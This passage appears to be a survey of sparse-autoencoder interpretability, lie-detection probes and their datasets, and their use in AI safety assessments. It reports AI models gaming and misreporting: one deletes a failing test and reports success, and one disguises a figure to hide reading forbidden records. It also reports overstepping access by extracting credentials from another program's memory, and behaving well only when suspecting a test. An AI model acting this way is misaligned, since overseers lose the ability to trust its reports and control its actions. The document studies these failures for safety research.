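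They tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The smallest experiment had five features, each active 40% of the time, so an average of two were active at once (a true L0 of 2). The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started a second SAE from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, its versions of the other four features each gained a small component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, that component was negative.

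A short calculation shows why training rewards this. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature on a token that contains concept B, and concept A is sometimes present too. A appears in a share p of all tokens and in a share q of tokens with B. Assume that the two concepts have directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1, and that the SAE's fixed bias already supplies an amount p of A. If the feature for B also includes an amount c of A, the average squared error on tokens with B is

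$$q(1-p-c)^2+(1-q)(p+c)^2$$

This error is smallest when c = q − p. If A appears in 40% of all tokens and 70% of tokens with B, the best c is 0.3, which reduces the error from 0.30 to 0.21. The feature for B should therefore include some of A if the two concepts occur together more often than chance, a negative amount if they occur together less often, and none if they are unrelated.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture. With an L0 of 18, some were wrong but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88, so a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would choose the wrong one.

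An SAE whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong features at the end, while one whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 learned the right ones. A user is therefore unlikely to fix an SAE with too few active features just by raising its L0.

The true L0 of a real language model is unknown, so the researchers looked for an indirect sign. Features that contain parts of one another point in more similar directions. Their measure is the average similarity between all pairs of the dictionary's h features:

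$$c_{dec}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i,w_j)\right|$$

Here w_i is the direction of feature i. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs with the L0 it indicated also did best in tests where a probe could use only a few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features.

The artificial experiments are convincing about how the fault arises. The conclusion about public dictionaries is less certain because it relies on two indirect measures, and good probe performance doesn't prove that each feature matches something the model uses. The argument also depends on the assumption that a model's activations are sums of distinct features, each with a fixed direction.

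### How dictionary size and training affect the features

The sparsity penalty can also cause a feature to miss some examples of its concept. Suppose a model represents "dog" as the sum of a mammal direction and a dog direction, which are at right angles and each have a strength of 1. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, with a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). In a basic SAE, the penalty is proportional to total strength, so training favours the single feature, and the "mammal" feature then does not activate on dogs. This is called feature absorption, and it would mislead anyone who relied on the "mammal" feature to find every mention of a mammal.

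In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) proves more generally that no feature in an optimal dictionary is active only when another feature is also active. This rules out a "dog" feature that always appears with a "mammal" feature, even if the model represents the two concepts that way. The proof applies to an idealised SAE with the plain penalty, so it doesn't show how many features in a particular public dictionary have gaps.

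Larger dictionaries divide concepts more finely. A small dictionary's feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, can become separate features for base64 digits and letters in a larger one. Dorrell shows that this splitting continues as the dictionary grows, until every distinct direction in the data has its own feature. The number of features for a concept therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the SAE's maker chose. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) studies this with eight GPT-2 dictionaries, from 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell by more than half from the smallest to the largest, so reconstruction alone gave no reason to stop at any particular size.

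The features can also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Dorrell proves that all starting points lead to equally good solutions if the dictionary is large enough, but for N data points this can take N(N + 1)/2 features. For the 300 million tokens used to train each of Bloom's SAEs, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁶ features, while each SAE has only 24,576. A second training run could therefore produce a different set. Researchers can't tell from the theory how different the two sets would be, so they have to train several SAEs and compare them.

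In 2024, Bloom, a former computational biologist, argued that interpretability researchers should train many SAEs on the same model and show that the results agree, much as laboratories routinely sequence the same DNA many times. Agreement would rule out features that depend on a particular random initialisation, but not gaps or mixtures that the training objective favours, because those would appear in every run.

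Researchers can also use Dorrell's conditions to detect unfamiliar data. Real SAEs met the conditions on the texts they were trained on, and increasingly failed to meet them as the test texts became less similar to the training texts.

### Disputes about open dictionaries

Researchers disagree about how accurate a dictionary must be. Bloom first described the GPT-2 reconstructions as "pretty good". A reader objected that a 0.3 increase in loss was roughly the difference between the 2.8-billion and 410-million-parameter Pythia models. Another commenter thought this was probably about right, but pointed out that losses measured on different texts and with different tokenizers aren't really comparable. Bloom welcomed the comparison and offered to call the reconstructions good only relative to the team's earlier results.

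Others in the discussion argued that a dictionary can be useful for a narrow task, such as detecting lies, without reproducing everything the model does. Those who disagreed said that a method can always find some explanation that fits a narrow set of texts. If a dictionary doesn't work on the full range of texts, its features may not be the ones the model uses, and conclusions about new situations would be unreliable. The 128-token failure somewhat supports this worry, since the dictionaries had passed their test on shorter texts.

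Researchers also disagree about the right number of active features. A common rule of thumb is 20 to 100 for most models. Bloom thought that the true number might be very high, or that many weakly active features might not matter, and warned against choosing a number because others had used it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have since offered a way to choose one, but it relies on the assumption that a correct number exists.

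### Tests for which features are real

A dictionary has so many features that some will seem related to any behaviour by chance. If none of the 24,576 features in one of Bloom's dictionaries were related to a behaviour, a test with the usual 5% false positive rate would still select about 1,200 of them. Geneticists correct for the same problem when they test thousands of genes at once, and interpretability researchers have begun to use similar corrections.

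Moghadasi and Ghaderi used the Holm correction to find features linked to GPT-2's mistakes. They gave the model 300 sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Under the correction, the strongest result must have a p-value below 0.05 divided by 24,576, or about two in a million, and the limit relaxes slightly for each further result. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5% if the individual p-values are valid.

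They found 146 features that passed. The strongest was far more active on prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. Neuronpedia labelled it as responding to cryptographic keys, but it was responding to the word "keys", which appeared in 45 prompts as the object one person gave to another. GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the rest.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results don't show that the feature caused the failures by confusing two kinds of key. When they removed its contribution, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. A classifier that used the raw activations predicted failures as well as one that used the 100 strongest features. When they generated five different sets of prompts, "keys" caused trouble in all of them, but this feature ranked first in only one. The correction guarded against chance findings but didn't test whether the feature caused the failures.

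Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls a different kind of error, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected features. The method creates a "knockoff" of each feature, an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the answer. A classifier then receives both the features and the knockoffs. The score for feature j is

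$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

where the two terms are the sizes of the weights that the classifier gives to the feature and its knockoff. An irrelevant feature is equally likely to do better or worse than its knockoff. The number of features with strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are there by luck.

Enkhbayar applied this method to 4,096 movie review sentences and 512 features of Pythia-70M. The method selected 129 features with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

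The second part of that conclusion is too strong. The test measured only whether a feature helps to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so a good feature for French text would fail. A feature can also fail because another one carries the same information, which is likely in a dictionary that splits concepts across features. The 512 features were the most active of 32,768, so they don't represent the rest. The guarantee also requires the knockoffs to imitate the features accurately, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which is a poor match for features that are often exactly zero.

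Neither test predicts the effect of changing a feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that correlations can't determine this effect in general. Ordinary prompts show only how a model responds to the combinations of activations that occur in them, and changing a feature can produce a combination that never occurs. Two models could behave identically on all the prompts and still respond differently to the change.

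They propose estimating the effect from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive its output is to each activation:

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right]$$

Here H is the set of activations, Δ(H) is the planned change, F is the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, and ∇F is its gradient. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per prompt. Guo and colleagues tested this on four model-SAE pairs from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Among single-feature removals that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely 91% to 97% of the time. Predictions from correlations were right only 17% to 35% of the time. This is worse than guessing, perhaps partly because their correlation method used only the last token and predicted no change for features active only on earlier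 tokens.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem. The gradient method assumes that the model's sensitivity stays about the same throughout a change, so it is most accurate for small changes.

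## Labelled datasets reused to train deception and truth probes

To detect one property, such as whether a model is lying, a researcher can train a probe on labelled examples without needing a whole feature dictionary. Researchers write or collect texts, label each one (for instance as true or false), run the texts through a model and store the activations. The probe is trained only on the activations and labels, so it can learn any property that matches the labels, including one the researchers never considered.

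### A collection of 6,084 statements

Several of the best-known probes use statements from *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023). The 6,084 statements cover cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, Azaria and Mitchell turned tables of facts into true sentences, such as one giving hydrogen's atomic number as 1. They made false sentences by substituting a value from another row chosen at random, which changed hydrogen's atomic number to 34. They used ChatGPT to generate the scientific facts and their opposites, had two people check these, and removed the 48 that either questioned.

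They ran the statements through OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B and trained a small neural network on the activations. Each time, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2.

Other groups soon reused the statements. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on them in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and thank Azaria and Mitchell for access to their code and data. Marks and Tegmark took the company statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) from Levinstein and Herrmann's online copy. Zou and colleagues used the true scientific facts to build an honesty probe. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research repeated that set-up almost exactly in a 2025 study of deception probes. *Prompt-Guided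 Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) used the collection as a benchmark.

The copying is therefore much better documented than it was for the enzyme records, but the effect of any wrong labels is no better documented. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed a few doubtful items among the scientific facts, such as the statement that humans have five senses. Nobody has reported how many there are or whether they affected a later study. They would have had little effect on the work of Zou's team and Apollo, who labelled their examples by the instruction the model received, not by whether the statement was true.

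Careful checking doesn't remove every doubtful label. Azaria and Mitchell also had three people fact-check 245 sentences that OPT wrote. The three agreed with one another about 98% of the time, but all three marked as false a sentence saying that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day. Azaria and Mitchell say this is true in winter.

### Random and systematic tagging errors

The effect of wrong tags depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a probe is right a share a of the time, and a share e of the test tags are wrong at random. The probe agrees with a tag when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

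$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e$$

If the probe's true accuracy is 95% and 10% of the tags are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. Anyone who knows the tag error rate, e, can calculate the true accuracy from the measured accuracy, m, as (m − e)/(1 − 2e).

Random errors in the training labels usually do limited harm too, because nothing in the activations predicts them. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled all the labels, their network could fit only 62.5% of its training statements, compared with 86.4% with the real labels.

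Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the statements are popular myths that the dataset's creators believed and labelled as true in both the training and test sets. All the other labels are correct. The table compares a probe that detects truth with one that detects what most people believe, assuming the two differ only on the myths.

| What the probe detects | True accuracy | Measured, 10% random errors | Measured, myths tagged as true |
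|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Common belief | 90% | 82% | 100% |

The better probe still scores higher when the label errors are random, but when they are systematic, the worse probe gets a perfect score and training will favour it. That probe would be wrong every time on a new dataset made up entirely of myths. Testing on held-out data won't reveal the problem if those data contain the same error, as with the leaked signal in the cancer microbiome data.

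A probe can learn the wrong property even when every label is correct. Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that would match the labels in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset almost perfectly, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and easy to verify online.

### Probes that failed on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the first of these possibilities. Their probes, trained on the activations of a larger model, LLaMA 30B, classified 81% to 83% of the scientific facts correctly. They then negated some of the facts, for example by changing "orbits" to "doesn't orbit". Accuracy on the negated facts fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated company statements to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

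Marks and Tegmark offer a likely explanation. Given "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B still assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. True endings therefore tend to be probable in ordinary statements and improbable in negated ones. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For Spanish vocabulary, it was 0.95 and −0.89. A probe that detected only whether two words go together, such as "Paris" and "France", would do well on the ordinary statements and badly on the negated ones.

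Marks and Tegmark built new datasets to separate such properties from truth. They kept only cities with more than 500,000 people and a name unique on their list. For false sentences, they chose countries in proportion to how often each was the right answer, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous words by hand. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) also addresses the negation problem, and reports a classifier that is 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

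Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found a different weakness in the original collection. Random substitution produces absurd falsehoods, such as a zebra that moves by flying, which a model would rarely generate itself. The team first repeated the original experiment and got almost the same accuracy. They had to use the published copy of the statements because the code that generated the false ones doesn't fix its random choices, so it produces a different set each time it runs.

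They then made new false statements that were about as plausible to the model as the true ones. Using the best layer of Llama 2, scores for probes trained on the original collection fell from 83% to 74% on the five topics built from tables. For animals, scores fell from 79% to 58%, though the new animal set had only 116 statements.

In a harder test, the team trained and tested probes on the models' own answers to quiz questions, keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. The probes averaged just 56% to 59% accuracy. The models may not have known many of the answers, which would have left little for a probe to find.

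### Instructions used as tags

A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it, so true/false labels are not enough for a lie detector. Zou's team showed a model the same true facts after two opposite instructions, one to be honest and one to be untruthful, and Apollo did the same with "dishonest" in place of "untruthful". The instruction determined the label, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting only the instruction. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* points out that researchers often validate such probes on closely related datasets, where this shortcut may still work.

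Von Klinski and colleagues looked for shortcuts in eight published probes, including one based on the work of Bürger, a member of their team. They had Llama 3.3 70B play characters who give false answers, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt. The team then put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was labelled true or false.

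In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows some of the results. Each score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more honest than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | False answer obeys the format |
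|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark's statements, as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Zou's honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Apollo's honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play stories | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new dataset | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the older probes usually rated the false answer as more honest. They seem to have partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Apollo's instruction probe may have inherited this fault from Zou's design, but copying can't explain all the failures, since the probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish words did just as badly. More likely, several groups' datasets all lacked truthful answers that disobey an instruction.

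The new dataset combines Marks and Tegmark's statements with Azaria and Mitchell's element statements, which Bürger and colleagues had filtered for quality. For the elements, the model receives an instruction, such as to answer "No" to every question, even when the right answer is "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove the formatting shortcut, so the perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, and the results with the characters are more informative. On Gemma 4 31B, a different group's probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt, so there are probably other shortcuts still to find.

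### When a false reply is a lie

Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie even when the model is playing a character who believes it. Other researchers would disagree, because a deception label depends on what the model believes and intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers as yet lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai was also an author of the Apollo study.

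Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without aiming to change what Alice believes. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts its behaviour to what the user seems to think.

Role-play also produces doubtful labels. MASK, a public honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK's rules would count this as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several models how realistic MASK's prompts were, and most rated them much less realistic than real users' prompts.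 The team acknowledges that the question may have made the models more likely to call the prompts unrealistic. The same doubt applies to a scenario Apollo used, in which the model plays a trading bot and can lie to its boss about insider trading.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues think that Gemini had probably accepted the new identity, so its claim to be Qwen would not be a lie. They doubt that it was just obeying the prompt, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

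Smith and colleagues found another problem in an early version of Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled lies. In one part, a user asks a multiple-choice biology question and says that the right answer will help to build a weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model normally gets the question right. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Smith and colleagues did not check whether the models in the original study behaved the same way, and the makers of Liars' Bench have since toned down the prompts.

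*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also used Liars' Bench, training probes on its transcripts from four models and testing them on three further types of lie. Only Llama had data for all three types, so even a shared dataset did not allow a full comparison between models.

Some researchers avoid judging intent by labelling statements that the model knows to be false. This makes labelling easier but leaves out some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) shows that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Researchers still have to establish what the model believes. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, models that earlier researchers had trained to lie often did not clearly hold the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, which makes both good and bad results from those models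 hard to interpret.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore used 13 models whose hidden beliefs appeared in their written reasoning and affected how they did other tasks. Both types of probe did much worse on these models than on models that had only been prompted to lie. A language model that read the reasoning was the most accurate, at 82%. Part of its advantage came from how the beliefs were verified, which favoured models whose beliefs were easy to read in their reasoning.

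### New datasets made from old ones

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since released 163,016 transcripts with *Telling FIBS*, and 76% of them build on existing datasets, including MASK. The team, at the research group FAR.AI, typically took a conversation with a truthful or deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". A tag records whether this last reply is false. The transcript usually contains enough information to determine that, so the same tags work for many models.

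The method also carries over mistakes in the old tags. If the source dataset wrongly marks an honest answer as deceptive, the "Yes" after it will be wrongly tagged as false and the "No" as true. Nobody has shown that this happened often. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their tags are wrong. If those errors were random, they would lower the measured accuracy of a 95% accurate probe only to about 94.3%. But the estimate comes from comparing the tags with those of Claude Fable 5, which used a definition similar to the team's own, so it would miss any errors caused by the definition itself.

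Shared datasets still have large advantages. Researchers can compare probes on the same examples, and more people can look for faults. Levinstein and Herrmann could create the negated statements because Azaria and Mitchell gave them the originals. Servedio and colleagues could not have repeated the first experiment without the published copy.

Researchers have mostly responded to the faults by building new datasets, and the old one remains in use. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* used Azaria and Mitchell's collection as a benchmark in November 2024, more than a year after Levinstein and Herrmann published their criticism. The faults in these datasets and the reuse of their contents are both well documented, but no known study has traced a false published conclusion to a wrong label that one group copied from another.

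## Where safety assessments depend on features and labels

A wrong label in a safety assessment could affect a company's decision to release a model, whereas one in a research paper mainly misleads other researchers. Anthropic uses features in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new Claude models. Features help its researchers look for things that don't appear in a model's text, such as signs that it is treating a scenario as a possible test.

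### Suppressing suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against the model. The model never misbehaved, but more than 80% of its responses mentioned that the scenario looked like a test. It might therefore have behaved well only because it recognized the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how the company used features to investigate this possibility.

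Its researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of an unfinished version of the model, and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other versions. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people rewrote the labels of the features that interested them most. The researchers then looked for features that had become more active on the honeypots during training. A feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" increased the most. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety" also rose sharply on some of the misalignment tests.

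To test whether these four features affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed each one by steering the activations away from its direction. It did the same with six more features and with four directions that didn't come from the SAE. It calculated each of these directions from a pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

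Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also made it misbehave. The misbehaviour rate was 8% to 9% at most, and for most directions it was 1% to 5% or zero. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced the mentions less and never caused misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause misbehaviour.

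Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. This conclusion is fairly well supported, because only some of the evidence depends on labels. Suppressing a direction calculated from paired prompts, which needs no label, made the model delete incriminating files that it had otherwise refused to delete.

The explanation depends more on the labels. A direction might combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, and suppressing it would then weaken both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, partly because the features' example texts did not seem to be about ethics. Example texts are not a very good check for this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, when an SAE had too few active features, its features contained small components of other concepts, and a small component might not show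 in the top examples.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to a research proposal from Google DeepMind, describes the experiment as turning a suspicious 0% into a more believable 8%. That 8% was close to the highest of 14 results, and Anthropic had adjusted the steering to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. The effect varied between tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression led to one or a few bad actions, and on a set about financial crimes it led to none.

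Steering can also create effects that don't occur naturally, so Anthropic checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the four main features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

### Repeating the experiment on later models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on later models, with mixed results. In Claude Opus 4.5, suppression reduced the mentions of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour, according to Tim Hua, who works on similar steering experiments. Hua guessed that new training had made the model's good behaviour depend less on thinking about being tested. Hua also wanted Anthropic to steer several layers at once until the mentions stopped. A commenter objected that this might only stop the model from mentioning its suspicions.

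Suppression made Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat more willing to help with misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case real misuse would also make it suspicious. Mowshowitz thought it should not be very hard to find out which was right.

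For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic suppressed only directions calculated from paired prompts. The result was similar to the one for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not depend on an SAE or its labels.

The November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared to influence it. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, meaning the evidence linked the suspicion to a particular choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

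### Reading a model's motives from labels

Anthropic relied more heavily on SAE features to explain why early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took actions that users had not authorised. Its researchers also used an "activation verbalizer", a model that describes activations in words and may invent details. They tested some of their findings by steering, but not all:

| Finding about Mythos Preview | Main internal evidence | Steering test |
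|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test reduces some misbehaviour | Directions from paired prompts | Yes |
| Positive emotion makes destructive actions more likely | Directions from stories about emotions | Yes |
| The model represented a search for credentials as risky | SAE features and verbalizer | One feature |
| The model hid two violations | SAE features and verbalizer | None reported |
| The model considered a grader without mentioning it | Verbalizer | No |

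The findings with the most thorough steering tests are therefore the ones that depend least on the SAE's labels.

Anthropic steered only one of the SAE features in the table, and its label was a poor guide to the effect, though it may describe the feature's examples well. The model had needed a credential it didn't have and tried to extract one from the memory of another running program. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory. Amplifying the feature usually made the model stop and refuse because the task was unsafe, whereas one might expect from the label that it would encourage the search. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model then tried ordinary methods instead. In some other situations, moderate amplification made bad behaviour more common, but stronger amplification made it less common.

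Anthropic reports no such test for the two cases in which the model hid a violation. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records but accidentally saw the answer to its task in them. It submitted the answer and widened the margin of error so that the figure would look less suspicious. Features related to avoiding suspicion and "strategic manipulation" were active at the time. Much the same motive appeared in the model's written reasoning, so the conclusion that it was hiding a violation would probably hold even if a label were wrong.

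Feature labels matter more when the model's written reasoning reveals nothing. Anthropic took active features as a sign that Mythos Preview often had some awareness that its actions were unsafe or broke rules. But a feature for rule-breaking can also be active because the text is about rule-breaking. Anthropic's monitoring software has to discard cases where the model was just reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. Anthropic is more definite in the summary of its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5, writing that its interpretability analyses indicate that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive".

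### When a search finds nothing

The absence of an active feature can also mislead researchers. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens. The SAE had active features for knowingly breaking rules, but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the verbalizer and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the right feature. This is reasonable, since the instructions mentioned a reward for passing the tests. But a researcher with only the SAE might have concluded that the model was not thinking about grading.

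Elsewhere in the same assessment, Anthropic did treat the absence of active features as evidence. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the database query that revealed the forbidden answer, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had seen the answer by accident. That is probably right, because the model was working on an unrelated problem. But the result would have looked the same if the SAE had no feature for the relevant motive.

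How reassuring an unsuccessful search should be depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a model has some hidden motive, and let s be the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden motive after it finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

The search succeeds only if the SAE has learned a feature for the motive, the label lets researchers recognise it, and the feature is active on the text they examine. If each of these independently has an 80% chance, s is about 51%, and a search that finds nothing lowers an initial probability of 30% only to 17%. If s were 95%, the probability would fall to 2%.

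Researchers can estimate s by giving models hidden motives and counting how often a search finds them. Marks and colleagues did something similar in 2025, but with only one model. They trained it to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had been a good alternative to the SAE-based method, and that the training data had been easier to understand without interpretability than expected. The study therefore showed that SAEs can help in an audit, but not that they were necessary for this one.

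### Google DeepMind's search for harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that public dictionaries poorly captured whether a user was asking for something harmful. They trained detectors for such requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards.

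A probe trained on the raw activations scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature matched it. Detectors that combined several features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but did worse on the new ones. The team had expected these detectors to do better than the probe on new prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn irrelevant patterns.

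The SAEs' training data explained part of the gap. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model were trained on that model's activations, but those activations came from ordinary training text formatted as user prompts instead of real conversations. Further training on the model's own conversations improved the results but didn't close the gap.

The activations clearly contained information about harmful intent, but the best single SAE feature missed cases that a simple probe caught. The team could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Either way, a safety monitor relying on that feature alone would have missed those cases.

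The SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, and one of the features that best separated them from the harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison. The probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison slightly understates how useful the SAEs were.

### What the negative result implies

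Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues decided to give SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested somewhat too much in it. They still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

Marks thought the experiment was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors. A detector that uses few concepts doesn't necessarily work better on new data. Marks also argued that when a method that doesn't use interpretability wins, this usually counts against interpretability as a whole for that task, not just SAEs. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and on known faults such as missing features. They added that if the case for SAEs is that they are useful, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

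They also disagreed about where interpretability could be most valuable. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated, and thought more would come from cases where researchers can't collect examples that isolate the problem. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what people believe. A commenter doubted that such cases would be common if developers put enough effort into creating the data.

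Despite these differences, Marks agreed with another participant that SAEs are more like clustering, a way of grouping similar data, than a method for discovering a model's true concepts. Marks also accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model had good reason to be disappointed. A safety assessment can rule out a motive by searching the labels only if the dictionary is close to exhaustive.

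### Dictionaries that outsiders cannot check

The DeepMind study started from public dictionaries, while the ones behind Anthropic's system cards are private. An error in a private dictionary can't spread to groups that never receive it. The system cards also don't depend on Gemma Scope, so they can't have inherited its faults. They could still have similar faults, since Anthropic also uses language models to write most of its labels.

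These private assessments have used some public material. Hua reports that the steering experiments on Opus 4.5 used prompts from a paper Hua co-wrote. A flaw in those prompts could have affected Anthropic's results, though nobody has reported such a flaw.

Errors can also spread within a company. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" appears in Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training and in both cases of hidden violations. If this is the same feature each time and its label is too broad, all three analyses share that error.

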